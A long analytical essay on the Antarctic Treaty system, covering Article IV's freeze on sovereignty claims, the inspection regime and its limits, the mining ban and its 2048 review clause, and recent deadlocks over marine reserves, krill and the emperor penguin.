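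Hayton recounts that Japan reserved its rights in Antarctica in a note to Chile in 1940, then gave up any claim there in the peace treaty of 1951. But Japan had just lost a war, and none of the seven claimant states was under that sort of pressure. A government that gave up its land voluntarily would have had to explain itself at home.

A court judgment would have produced losers, which is presumably why Argentina and Chile refused to go to The Hague in 1955. Partition could not have satisfied Britain, Argentina and Chile, which all wanted the same peninsula, although it looks more promising than a judgment because most of the map was already divided into wedges and one large wedge was free. Hayton wrote that the claimants would have been pleased to see the United States take the free wedge, because Washington would then have tacitly accepted that wedge-shaped claims were valid. This was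 a drawback for the United States, which recognised no claims. Chile had rejected joint sovereignty in 1948.

Each of these methods settles who owns Mirny, but each requires at least one government to admit something it had spent years denying. Article IV requires no such admission, but as a result nobody knows which court should try the cook.

### One phrase with two meanings

The dispute soon spread to the sea. By the late 1970s most governments accepted that a coastal state could control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shores. Australia could therefore control the fishing off Mirny if it owned the coast there, but if nobody owned the coast, the water was high seas and Soviet trawlers could fish freely.

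The earlier 1972 convention on seals had got round this by making each government responsible for its own nationals and ships, while reaffirming Article IV. *The Continental Shelf of Antarctica* (Oude Elferink, 2002) describes how Argentina still declared that the convention did not impair its rights at sea, and how the Soviet Union objected that this declaration conflicted with Article IV. The underlying disagreement is about what counts as a new claim. Some lawyers think that a fishing zone declared after 1961 is a new claim, and that Article IV forbids it. Others reply that the article concerns territorial sovereignty, and that rights to zones at sea follow from sovereignty over the land.

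The negotiators of 1980 avoided the question through their choice of the area to cover. The *Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources*, which set up a commission (CCAMLR) to manage fishing, covers the sea south of 60° South and a large area north of it that includes islands such as Kerguelen, which everyone agrees is French. One provision protects any right or claim to exercise "coastal state jurisdiction" anywhere "within the area to which this Convention applies".

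A Soviet diplomat could read this as referring to Kerguelen and similar islands, because in his view there were no coastal states further south. An Australian could read it as also covering the coast at Mirny. The drafters named neither because naming the islands would have made the claimants seem to concede that they had no rights off Antarctica, while naming the Antarctic coast would have made the other states seem to accept that it had owners. The next provision protects each party's recognition or non-recognition of such rights, much like paragraph 1(c) of Article IV.

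The French still wanted something firmer for their islands, and the chairman of the conference supplied it in a separate statement, to which no government objected. Under it, France may exclude the waters around Kerguelen and Crozet from any conservation measure, and the same applies to other islands where all parties recognise "the existence of State sovereignty". The statement covers South Georgia, which Britain and Argentina both claim, without naming the owner, because nobody doubts that some state owns it.

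Lawyers call this method "constructive ambiguity" or the "bifocal approach". Like Article IV of the 1959 treaty, it leaves the dispute undecided, but Article IV makes the disagreement explicit and gives each side a paragraph that protects it. In the convention, both sides rely on the same phrase and interpret it differently, which works only as long as nobody has to apply the phrase to a particular stretch of Antarctic water.

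Governments rarely have to say whose waters these are, because the fishing rules don't depend on it. A Soviet captain off Mirny could obey a catch limit without asking whose water he was in, and Australia could accept the same limit in what it regarded as its own zone. The commission makes such decisions by consensus, so both governments would have had a say in the limit. Ambiguity about the size of the catch, however, would have been useless to everyone.

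### Who gains from a freeze?

Preserving the status quo suited the seven claimant states and the two superpowers better than everyone else. *Ingenious and innocuous?* (Scott, 2011) examines Article IV as a form of imperialism.

Some governments had something to lose. Hayton reports that Uruguay appointed a commission in 1956 to study its rights in Antarctica, and that people in Brazil and Peru were also speculating about claims. India asked the United Nations in 1956 and 1958 to deal with Antarctica as a concern of the whole world. The United States invited none of these countries to the Washington conference. The Soviet Union tried to widen it, and Poland asked to attend but had to wait until June 1961, when it joined the treaty without a vote.

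France can still rely on a landing in 1840 to support its claim, but a country that first reached Antarctica in the 1980s can't base a claim on anything it has done there, because all of it happened while the treaty was in force. Mahathir, the prime minister of Malaysia, objected in a 1982 speech quoted by Beck that uninhabited lands no more belonged to their discoverers than colonies did to the colonial powers.

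The voting rule adds to the imbalance because polar research is expensive. A poor country can join the treaty but can't vote until it pays for a serious research programme. The title of Yao (2021), *An international hierarchy of science*, describes this arrangement well.

These critics do not all want the same thing. Uruguay might have liked part of Antarctica, whereas Mahathir wanted nobody to own it. The ban on new claims hurts Uruguay but somewhat helps Mahathir's cause. His objection is to the old claims, which Article IV preserves.

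The usual reply is that no other text would have got the necessary signatures. *Averting the Battle for Antarctica* credits the treaty's existence to Chile's proposal for a freeze, and the negotiations support this. Chile had refused even to share its claim, and France had objected to a paragraph that only mentioned other states' doubts. Defenders can add that joining the treaty does not endorse any claim, since paragraph 1(c) allows a government that regards every claim as a relic of empire to join and keep saying so.

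This explains well why the twelve governments agreed to the text. It is less convincing as a defence of the text's fairness, because it takes for granted which governments were invited. Chile's objections counted because Chile took part in the negotiations, while the negotiators in Washington did not have to find out what terms India would have accepted. *Averting the Battle for Antarctica* itself suggests that, without a treaty, the United Nations would probably have been asked to step in, and the claimants and superpowers would have lost influence. Although Article IV was neutral between Australia and the Soviet Union, it was hardly neutral between those two and a country that had no part in the negotiations, such as Uruguay.

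Brazil, Peru and India all joined later, evidently preferring membership on these terms to staying outside. This is some evidence that the terms were tolerable, though not that they were fair.

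## What did disarmament and inspection add to the freeze?

Article IV removed the legal reward for building in Antarctica, but it did not limit what a government could build. Under that article alone, the Soviet Union could not have used its Mirny station to support a claim to land that Australia claimed, but it could have turned the station into a bomber base. The treaty's rules on weapons, research and inspection addressed that danger, and most of them are conduct rules.

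### What the parties agreed to do and not do

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases and fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. William Muntean, a former State Department adviser on Antarctica, argues in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, that people wrongly treat these examples as the main test of what is prohibited. The wording supports him, because the article prohibits military measures "inter alia", or among other things. But the treaty never defines "peaceful", so it is hard to know what else is banned.

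The article also has a large exception, which lets governments use military staff and equipment for research or "any other peaceful purpose". The American programme still depends on this exception. According to *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica* (2026), a notice from DVIDS, the US military's media service, people from the Air Force, Navy, Army and Coast Guard all support the programme. An air force crew may therefore fly scientists to McMurdo, but may not use the same aircraft to practise an attack there.

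Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste but allows nuclear power, so a government could run a station on a reactor as long as it took the waste away.

Under Article III, governments share their research plans and results and exchange scientists between stations, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", so a reluctant government can easily hold back. The exchanges probably also help disarmament, because a foreign physicist who spends the winter at Mirny is likely to learn more about the station than an inspector who stays for an afternoon.

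### How an inspection works

Article VII gives the Consultative Parties the right of inspection. Suppose Australia wants to inspect Mirny. It appoints observers, who must be Australian nationals, and sends their names to the other Consultative Parties. It doesn't need permission, and it doesn't have to give a reason or say where the observers are going.

The observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to all areas of Antarctica. At Mirny they can enter every building and examine the equipment. They can also board ships and aircraft, but only at places where these are loading or unloading cargo or people, so a Soviet ship passing along the coast would not have to stop for them.

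Any Consultative Party may also observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time, which helps when a station is hard to reach. Australian observers did this in 2010 at Molodezhnaya, a Russian station, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*.

Inspectors also need declarations to compare with what they see. Every member must therefore give advance notice of its expeditions, the stations its nationals occupy, and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. An undeclared soldier at Mirny would put the Soviet Union in breach even if his work there was peaceful.

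States inspect one another, and no international agency carries out any of this work. According to Muntean, the United States insisted on being able to inspect alone because it had found inspections with several other countries difficult during the Korean War. The treaty had no permanent office for its first four decades. The secretariat in Buenos Aires now has a staff of ten, and its head says in CSIS's *Governing Antarctica in 2026* (2026) that its work is mostly documents, translation, databases and help with exchanging information.

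This arrangement prevents any committee from delaying an inspection or weakening the report, but it also favours rich countries. In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), France pointed out that the cost of an inspection and the need for ships and aircraft can be an obstacle. A state without an icebreaker has the same right to inspect as the United States but may have no way to reach the sites.

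### Why the freeze and inspection needed each other

The State Department paper with the American delegation's minimum terms began with peaceful use, "an effective right of inspection by the U.S. of all activities in Antarctica", and the freeze. It treated these as a group, for example by reserving freedom of research for "all who conform" to all three. Compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice was on a separate list of terms the delegation should support strongly but might give up, so Washington was willing to sign a treaty without it, but not one without inspection.

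The paper doesn't explain why these terms belonged together, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. A freeze without disarmament would have been dangerous for the claimant states. Australia was in effect giving up trying to remove the Soviets from land it considered Australian, so it needed another assurance that they wouldn't bring weapons there. Muntean thinks this is why the seven claimants insisted on Articles I and V. That seems right for Article I but incomplete for Article V, since Argentina would have had reason to fear fallout even if it had claimed nothing.

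Without the freeze, a claimant state that stopped sending warships and marines to Antarctica would have risked weakening its claim.

Before the treaty, inspections would also have complicated the dispute over sovereignty. If Australian officials had inspected the Soviet station at Mirny in 1957 with Soviet permission, Australia could have argued that the Soviets had accepted its authority. If Soviet officials had inspected an Australian station without asking and Australia had not objected, the Soviets could have argued that Australia was not behaving like an owner. Both governments therefore had a reason to refuse inspections even if they had no weapons to hide. Article IV removed that reason, because an inspection is one of the "acts or activities" that cannot support or weaken a claim.

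In 2020, Muntean led an American inspection team to the Ross Sea region, which New Zealand claims, without telling New Zealand they were going. He writes that this underscored that no country's claim can impede an unannounced inspection. The official announcement, carried in HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*, also emphasized that all of Antarctica is accessible "despite territorial claims". A state would normally be outraged if foreign officials searched buildings on its territory without its knowledge, but New Zealand lost nothing by this inspection, at least in law.

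Inspection also gave the claimants back a little of what they had given up. Like an owner, a claimant state can find out what others are doing on the land by sending observers, without having to assert ownership. Claimants seem to value this. Argentina and Chile have carried out all their inspections inside the areas they claim, and Britain has carried out six of its eight inside its own. Muntean attributes this partly to convenience and partly to curiosity about what others are doing in "their" area. At least one British or Argentine official has probably also thought of these visits as patrols.

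The United States also wanted to get the Soviet Union used to being inspected. At the time, Moscow was refusing to accept inspection in talks on nuclear testing and general disarmament. Herman Phleger, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate that Antarctica would provide practical experience of international inspection. It was a good place to begin, presumably because neither side had much to hide there.

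### The inspection record

New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. Starting with an ally was a sensible way to make inspections seem normal. The Americans followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the team to remember that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The United States published the team's findings.

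By early 2024 governments had carried out 60 inspections, roughly one a year. The figures below are from CSIS, except the Australian total, which is from the Australian Antarctic Program.

| State | Inspections | Details |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | Only two between 2013 and early 2024 |
| Australia | 12 | Six of them since 2000 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 138 sites, mostly on joint inspections |
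| China | 2 | 1990 and 2015 |
| Russia | 2 | Both with the United States, in 2012 |

The number of American inspections is uncertain. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections* (2024) put it at 15. In *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026), Muntean called a January 2026 inspection the sixteenth, although he had counted 17 two years earlier. The two joint inspections with Russia may account for the difference.

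Twelve states carried out inspections in the treaty's first three decades and 22 in the next three. But Antarctica has 114 research stations, 44 of them open all year, according to China Decoded's *Pole to Pole*, a Newsweek newsletter. One inspection a year seems very little for that many stations, although a single voyage can cover many sites. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Britain, Peru and Australia visited 14 working stations, eight closed ones and five historic sites on one joint inspection.

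Coverage is also uneven. In the 2017 discussions, South Africa and Argentina noted that inspectors visited some stations much more often than others. Governments were using a list of stations that nobody had inspected since the environmental protocol came into force in 1998. Australia replied, reasonably, that many of these were small summer stations and that inspectors should concentrate on the large ones.

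The 2020 inspection shows what inspectors can find out. The Americans announced the names of their team in December 2019 but not its destinations, and gave the stations about 36 hours' notice before reaching the first. A station could hide a few rifles in that time, but probably not a radar or a stock of missiles.

The team visited a South Korean station, an Italian station, one that China was building on Inexpressible Island, a runway and a protected area. The inspectors went wherever they wanted and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. They found military personnel, which the treaty allows, only at the stations of two American allies, Italy and South Korea. Their complaints were about other things. For example, they urged China to submit the final environmental evaluation for its station, which it did in October 2021.

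The Chinese station was still a building site, so the clean result is weak evidence about the station that opened there in 2024 as Qinling. In January 2026 American inspectors inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, in the sector Australia claims, but did not return to Qinling. That May the treaty parties met in Hiroshima and "welcomed" the American report, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). China and Russia attended the meeting, which suggests that inspection remains fairly routine even between rivals.

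Advance notice works much less well. Governments have filed reports through a shared website since 2012, but CSIS reports that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed in each of the previous ten years. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022. The treaty requires governments to report their military personnel and equipment, but almost none do. In Hiroshima the parties adopted a resolution urging one another to "redouble efforts".

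These gaps make accusations hard to assess. Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told Newsweek that the US administration believed China had undeclared military personnel at its Antarctic bases. He offered no evidence. If he is right, China has broken the rule on advance notice, whatever those people are doing. But nearly everyone neglects that rule, so a missing notice is weak evidence that a country is hiding troops rather than being careless about paperwork.

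### What an inspector cannot see

Satellites in polar orbits pass near the poles on every circuit, so a dish in Antarctica can collect data from them more often than one near the equator. Both weather satellites and spy satellites use these orbits. A ground station could serve both and would look the same as one that served only weather satellites.

China's Qinling station worries American analysts most. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a 2023 CSIS warning that the station would include a satellite ground station and might be positioned to intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand and track rockets launched there. The warning is a judgement about what the site would make possible, not evidence that China is doing it. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), published by the Polish research institute OSW, goes somewhat further and describes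 China's Antarctic research facilities as playing an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space.

Other countries besides China have such equipment. Muntean's list of things to watch includes telescopes, undersea cables if anyone lays them, and ground equipment for the American, Russian, Chinese and European satellite navigation systems, all of which can guide warships as well as research ships.

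An inspector at Qinling could photograph and measure the dish and ask the staff what it was for, but she could not easily find out who used the data after it reached China. Article VII opens "stations, installations and equipment" to inspectors but doesn't mention records or data, so the staff could argue that she had no right to see their files.

Even with complete access, an inspector might not be able to tell whether a dish is legal. Suppose she learned that the Chinese navy used a tenth of its data. Article I allows military equipment for peaceful purposes, so it can't matter very much who owns the dish. But the article doesn't specify how much military use turns a scientific instrument into a "measure of a military nature". The drafters were thinking of forts and manoeuvres, which an inspector can recognise on sight. A dish's legality depends on its purpose, which she can't determine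 by looking at it. The same difficulty affects checking compliance with AI agreements.

Muntean suggests that governments report more about equipment of this kind, if necessary by adding questions to the shared website. This would take little effort, but governments leave the existing questions about military equipment blank.

### If an inspector found a missile

A missile at a research station would plainly breach the treaty, but an inspector who found one could not seize it or close the station. Her government would send her report to the other Consultative Parties and would probably publish it, as the United States has done since the 1960s.

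Treaty meetings decide by consensus, so the accused government could block any decision against itself. The other parties could demand talks, but they could not take it to court without its consent. The treaty has no fines and no procedure for suspending or expelling a member.

That leaves publicity and diplomatic pressure. These may have helped with China's environmental evaluation, which required little sacrifice from China, but they might achieve much less against a weapon that a government badly wanted to keep. The treaty made it more likely that other countries would discover a Soviet base while it was still small, and it gave them a rule to cite that the Soviet Union had signed. Removing the base would still have required force, as Eisenhower had pointed out.

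The accused government would also have to consider that if it kept its missile, its rivals would have little reason to continue observing the ban, and a claimant state would find it much harder to tolerate foreign stations on land it regarded as its own.

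## Has the freeze lasted, and what has kept it in place?

No government has announced a new claim to any part of Antarctica since the treaty came into force in June 1961. Norway came closest to enlarging an existing claim in 2015, when its government said it had never objected to interpreting the claim as reaching the South Pole. Norway had left the claim's southern edge undefined in 1939, so the statement could be taken as a clarification, and it caused little controversy. No one has shown that a government has built a military base on the continent.

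But the claimant states still act like owners. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman, Silvia Morella de Palma, to its base at Hope Bay, where Argentine machine-gunners had fired over British heads in 1952. Her son Emilio, born in January 1978, was the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Chile later opened a small village for families. In 2012 Britain named part of its claim Queen Elizabeth Land, and Argentina protested. Under Article IV, none of these acts can strengthen a claim, so the governments probably didn't fully trust the article and were also trying to please voters at home.

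### The Falklands war

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Britain and Argentina both claim the islands and the Antarctic Peninsula. About 900 people died before the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June.

The fighting in the 1982 Falklands War never crossed 60° South, the northern limit of the treaty area. In the South Orkney Islands, just south of that line, a British and an Argentine station kept operating about 50 kilometres apart. Diplomats from both countries attended talks on Antarctic mining that opened in Wellington, New Zealand, that June.

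The treaty was probably not the only reason the Falklands War did not spread to the Antarctic Peninsula. The war took place in the southern autumn and winter, when ice makes the Peninsula hard to attack, and neither side needed anything there to win.

Southern Thule is a better test. Britain claimed these uninhabited volcanic islands, which lie about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary. In 1976 Argentina put a station there, and Britain protested. On 20 June 1982, six days after the surrender in the Falklands, British forces landed and removed the Argentines. Britain left alone the several Argentine stations south of the boundary, though they were also on land it claimed.

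Article IV might explain why Britain acted differently on the two sides of the boundary. North of it, Britain had to worry that a court would one day treat its tolerance of a foreign station as consent, but further south it did not. The low value of Antarctic land can't explain the difference, because the land on both sides was about equally cold and useless. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the Antarctic record gets, but it is only one case, and Britain had other reasons to act as it did. Southern Thule was easier to reach and belonged to the group of territories Britain had just gone to war over.

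### The mining treaty and the mining ban

The 1959 treaty contains no rules on mining. When oil prices rose in the 1970s, governments began to wonder what was under the ice, and mining was a harder problem for the freeze than research had been. Two rival claimants can both run weather stations on the same island without deciding who owns it. But mining raises the question of ownership, because a company wants an exclusive licence for its site, some government will want royalties, and granting licences and collecting royalties are an owner's job.

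In June 1988, after six years of talks, the Consultative Parties adopted a minerals convention that tried to get round this. A commission would open an area to mining only by consensus, and a committee of ten states would then supervise the work. The committee had to include any state that claimed the area, as well as the United States and the Soviet Union. Australia would therefore have had a seat on the committee for the sector it claimed, without anyone having to recognise its claim.

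The convention could not come into force without the claimant states, and in May 1989 Australia announced that it would not sign. France sided with Australia. Earlier that year an Argentine supply ship had run aground off the Peninsula and leaked fuel, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled far more oil in Alaska, so there was little public support for polar drilling. The Australian treasurer, Paul Keating, had also objected that Australia might lose sovereignty and royalties under the convention.

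The freeze survived two governments' decision to discard six years of work. The parties signed a new agreement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection, in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and it came into force on 14 January 1998. It bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. A ban suits the freeze much better than a licensing system does, because nobody has to issue a licence or share out royalties. The parties also gave up little by accepting it, since oil prices had fallen and no one had found a deposit worth mining.

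The exception for research is a weak spot. *Antarctica case tightens* (Walters, 2026), an article in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, reports that a Russian state-owned company's ship has surveyed the Antarctic seabed repeatedly since 2011, and that experts describe the work as prospecting for oil and gas. Geologists can use the same seismic equipment to study how continents broke apart and to look for oil. As with a satellite dish, an inspector would have to know the purpose of the survey to judge whether it was legal.

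### What can change in 2048

Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor its mining ban expires in 2048, though many people believe that at least the ban does. People used to believe, also mistakenly, that the treaty would expire in 1991. Even careful work can give a similar impression. OSW suggests that China may turn to mineral extraction after 2048, and a reader could easily conclude that mining becomes legal that year.

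From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any Consultative Party can ask for a conference to review it. The treaty has allowed a similar request since June 1991, and no government has ever made one.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Mining ban |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None | None |
| Change at any time | Every Consultative Party must agree and ratify | Same |
| One Consultative Party can call a review conference | Since June 1991 | From January 2048 |
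| Vote needed at that conference | A majority of the parties present, including a majority of Consultative Parties | A majority of parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 |
| Ratification needed afterwards | Every Consultative Party | Three-quarters of Consultative Parties, including all 26 |
| If the change is not in force in time | After two years, a party may give two years' notice and leave | After three years, a party may give two years' notice and leave |

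The protocol also requires the mining ban to continue unless binding rules are in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms. Those rules must protect every position that Article IV protects. Governments would therefore have to bring such rules into force, which they failed to do with the rules they negotiated in 1988, before anyone could lawfully mine.

If Russia wanted to mine in 2048, it could call a review conference on its own, but at least 20 of the 26 states would have to vote to lift the ban. All 26 would then have to ratify the change, so Australia or France could stop it again. Ukraine can block a change today, but it became a Consultative Party only in 2004, so its ratification would not be essential after a review conference.

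The exit clause in the last row of the table is the main weakness. If 20 states voted to lift the mining ban and Australia then refused to ratify the change, Russia could give notice after three years and leave the protocol two years later, in 2053 at the earliest. The United States held up the agreement in mid-1991 until it got this clause. But Russia would have to win the vote first, and it would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty after leaving the protocol, so any mine it opened could not support a claim to the land.

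None of this prevents a government from simply breaking the rules, in 2048 or next year.

### Putting the seabed on file

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further where its continental shelf extends beyond that. To establish the outer limit of an extended shelf, it must send data to a commission of scientists, normally within ten years of joining the convention. If the claimant states sent data for Antarctica, other governments might accuse them of making a new claim, but if they didn't, they might miss the deadline and lose the chance to establish a limit there.

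Australia avoided the problem in November 2004 by submitting its data for the Antarctic shelf with a note asking the commission not to examine them for the time being. Norway did the same in 2009. Britain, France and New Zealand left Antarctica out of their submissions and reserved the right to add it later. The United States replied to Australia that it recognised no Antarctic claim and appreciated the request. This exchange was roughly in line with the 1959 treaty, which let both governments keep their positions on sovereignty.

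Argentina included its Antarctic shelf in its April 2009 submission without asking the commission to hold off. Britain protested, and the commission declined to examine that part. Chile filed data for part of its Antarctic shelf in 2022.

So the claimants protected their positions without anyone having to rule on them. The episode also shows a limit of Article IV, which removes the reward for activity inside Antarctica but can't stop another body from setting a deadline. Once there was a deadline, governments again acted mainly to keep others from citing their inaction later.

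### The challenge at the United Nations

Malaysia followed up Mahathir's complaint about uninhabited lands in 1983, when it and Antigua and Barbuda put the "Question of Antarctica" on the agenda of the UN General Assembly. They wanted the whole world to have a say in how the continent was governed and a share of any wealth from it. The matter was urgent because the treaty parties were then negotiating mining rules in private.

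From 1985 the UN General Assembly passed resolutions calling for a halt to the mining talks and the exclusion of South Africa's apartheid government from treaty meetings. The treaty parties objected, and most refused to take part in the votes. They neither stopped the talks nor excluded South Africa. The resolutions weren't binding, and the critics had no say in how Antarctica was run.

But the treaty parties did let in the larger developing countries. Brazil and India became Consultative Parties in September 1983, and China and Uruguay followed in 1985. India, which had asked the UN to take up Antarctica in the 1950s, now had a vote and a reason to defend the system. The mining ban then put minerals, the main prize, off limits. The Assembly returned to consensus resolutions in 1994 and passed its last one on Antarctica in 2005. Malaysia itself joined the treaty in 2011.

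The campaign was a rather mild test of the freeze. It challenged the right of a small group to run Antarctica, and the group responded by expanding. The drawback came later, because each new Consultative Party also got a veto. The number of these parties has grown from 12 to 29.

### Ten years without a new marine reserve

The damage from those vetoes is clearest at sea. In 2009 the fishing commission, CCAMLR, promised to create a system of marine reserves across the Southern Ocean. It has created two reserves, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). One, south of the South Orkney Islands, dates from 2009, and the other, in the Ross Sea, dates from 2016.

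The commission's latest annual talks, in Hobart, ended on 30 October 2026 without a new reserve or new rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. Heilprin's *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (2026) reported that this was the tenth failure in a row. Governments have been considering three large reserves for years, off the Peninsula, off East Antarctica and in the Weddell Sea. Russia and China vetoed them in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

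The Peninsula reserve is a joint proposal by Argentina and Chile, which both claim much of the coast beside it. Article IV was supposed to make this sort of cooperation safe. Under it, each government can help protect the water without admitting that the other owns the shore. The two states blocking the proposal have no territorial claims in Antarctica. The deadlock is about fishing and who gets to restrict whom, and it would probably be much the same if no state claimed Antarctic territory.

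Key members agreed in Hobart to hold an extra meeting before the 2027 session to work on the Peninsula reserve and the krill rules together, according to a statement by the campaign Antarctica2030 in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026). Zac Goldsmith, a former British environment minister who supports the campaign, said the deadlock "does seem to be cracking". Campaigners have an incentive to sound hopeful, and an agreement to meet is modest progress after ten years.

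China's own proposal was a bigger surprise. *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (Walters, 2026) describes documents from September, attributed to the Chinese delegation, that propose a reserve of 127,000 square kilometres in the Cosmonauts Sea. Boats could catch krill there for part of every year, and the reserve would expire after 20 years. The Ross Sea reserve is about twelve times as large and lasts 35 years. The campaign's statement confirms that China introduced a proposal at the October meeting, which the commission did not adopt.

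This could be a concession, since China helped block most other reserves for about fifteen years and now accepts that it might want one. José María Figueres, a former president of Costa Rica who chairs Antarctica2030, listed it among the signs of Chinese environmental leadership in an interview with a Chinese state newspaper (Shen, 2026, *Former Costa Rican president praises Chinese efforts in marine protection*). A less friendly reading is that China wants a weak reserve to serve as the pattern for all the others. China also asked for changes to the general rules on reserves, similar to ones Russia has pushed (Walters, 2026, *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*). That makes the second reading seem more likely, though both could be true.

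The 20-year limit in China's plan matters because it would let any member of the commission, including China, end the new reserve by refusing to renew it, whereas a single member could preserve a reserve with no end date by refusing to change it. China and Russia have already blocked the renewal of a krill conservation measure. Walters recounts in the April article that several treaty parties complained in 2025 that this had led to the region's highest krill catch for decades. The fishery then closed early because boats had caught so much.

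### Hiroshima, May 2026

The treaty parties had the same problem at their annual meeting in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. An overwhelming majority wanted to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species because it is losing the sea ice it breeds on. China and Russia opposed the listing, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, so the parties did not list it.

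Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked to become Consultative Parties, but none succeeded. Ukraine blocked Belarus, while China and Russia blocked Canada, according to Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026). The Odessa Journal reported that India argued for admitting all three or none, which meant none because two were already blocked. Yevhen Dykyi, the head of Ukraine's Antarctic centre, complained that some parties "abuse veto rights to exert pressure". He has a point, although Ukraine used the same right to block Belarus, an ally of Russia, which had invaded Ukraine.

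The parties completed routine business, creating two small protected areas and revising the plans for thirteen others, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's communiqué. They also published the minutes in about a month, after a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea described in Walters's *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026). But they agreed only to keep working on rules for tourism. Japan urged governments to ratify a 2005 annex on liability for environmental emergencies, which is still not in force. *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026), from ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups, called the pace of decision-making "dangerously slow". The next meeting is in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

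### The arrest of Leonid Pshenichnov

Leonid Pshenichnov, a marine biologist, represented Ukraine at the fishing commission for about thirty years. On 11 September 2025 Russian authorities arrested him in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia has occupied since 2014, and accused him of treason. According to the accounts Walters found, no other state in the Antarctic system had ever arrested a member of another's delegation for work done within the system.

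The alleged charge sheet, which she saw, included the accusation that his work could cost Russia "opportunities" to exploit oil and gas on the Antarctic shelf, even though Russia is bound by the mining ban. According to his lawyer, the Russian security service had dropped this accusation by April 2026, and he is in prison mainly because he is accused of preparing a Ukrainian proposal in 2023. The proposal, which the commission rejected, would have limited one type of trawler to 70% of the krill catch in part of the Southern Ocean.

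Nearly everything known about the charges comes from Ukrainian sources, because the Russian authorities have closed the proceedings. Russia says publicly that the defendant is a Russian citizen and that the case does not concern the commission. Ukrainian officials reply that he has been a Ukrainian citizen since 1991 and took a Russian passport only because the occupation forced him to.

In October 2025 Australia condemned Pshenichnov's detention, with support from EU members, Norway, Britain, New Zealand and South Korea, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia detains 70-year-old Ukrainian Antarctic biologist Pshenychnov in occupied Crimea* (2025). A human-rights committee of the Swedish academies asked for his release in February 2026. Ukraine demanded his release again in Hiroshima, where Russia disputed its account. Walters's *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* (2026) reported that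 the treaty parties split over the case roughly between richer and poorer countries. The Ukrainian ambassador raised the case again in Hobart in October 2026. Pshenichnov, now 71, was still in pre-trial detention in Simferopol and his health was causing concern, according to ТСН's *Росія понад рік тримає в полоні українського вченого* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 19 October.

The treaty does not protect him. Its jurisdiction rule covers inspectors and exchange scientists only while they are in Antarctica, and he was in Crimea. Russia and Ukraine dispute sovereignty there, and no equivalent of Article IV sets that dispute aside. The governments in the Antarctic system agreed that work done in Antarctica would not count for or against a territorial claim, but that agreement does not stop a government from holding the work against the person who did it.

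If the case makes scientists afraid to draft proposals that a powerful state dislikes, the commission will get fewer such proposals without any state having to veto them.

### Why has the freeze lasted?

The freeze on claims and the ban on military bases have held for 65 years, although the parties now struggle to agree on protecting the emperor penguin. People have offered several explanations for why both have lasted. Which explanation is right matters to other negotiators, because they could copy Article IV but not Antarctica's icy conditions.

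The simplest explanation is that nobody wants Antarctica enough to break the rules. Disputes at sea fit this explanation fairly well, since governments have quarrelled hardest over krill, which people can sell. But a state can fish off a coast without owning it, so even a very valuable krill catch would give nobody much reason to make a claim. Minerals would give states a reason, but nobody has found any worth the cost of extraction. The low-value explanation is therefore hard to refute, though it doesn't easily account for Southern Thule, where two governments contested land that was just as worthless.

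Heap attributed the freeze to fear of a scramble for territory. That accounts well for the signatures in 1959, but it also implies that the freeze should weaken when one country becomes confident of winning. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and the United States could have pressed a claim with less to fear from Moscow than at any time since the war. Instead, it signed the mining ban. This suggests that fear of the Soviet Union was no longer a major reason the freeze held. Heap could still be right about the fear of a scramble, because an American claim might have led to a quarrel with Chile or New Zealand, and nothing in Antarctica was worth that.

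Article IV explains only why governments tolerate things in Antarctica that they would resist elsewhere. Britain could leave Argentine stations alone, the claimant states could file their seabed data and wait, and China could propose a reserve in a sea that lies off land claimed by Norway and Australia. None of these acts weakened any state's position on sovereignty. But the article can't explain why governments obey it.

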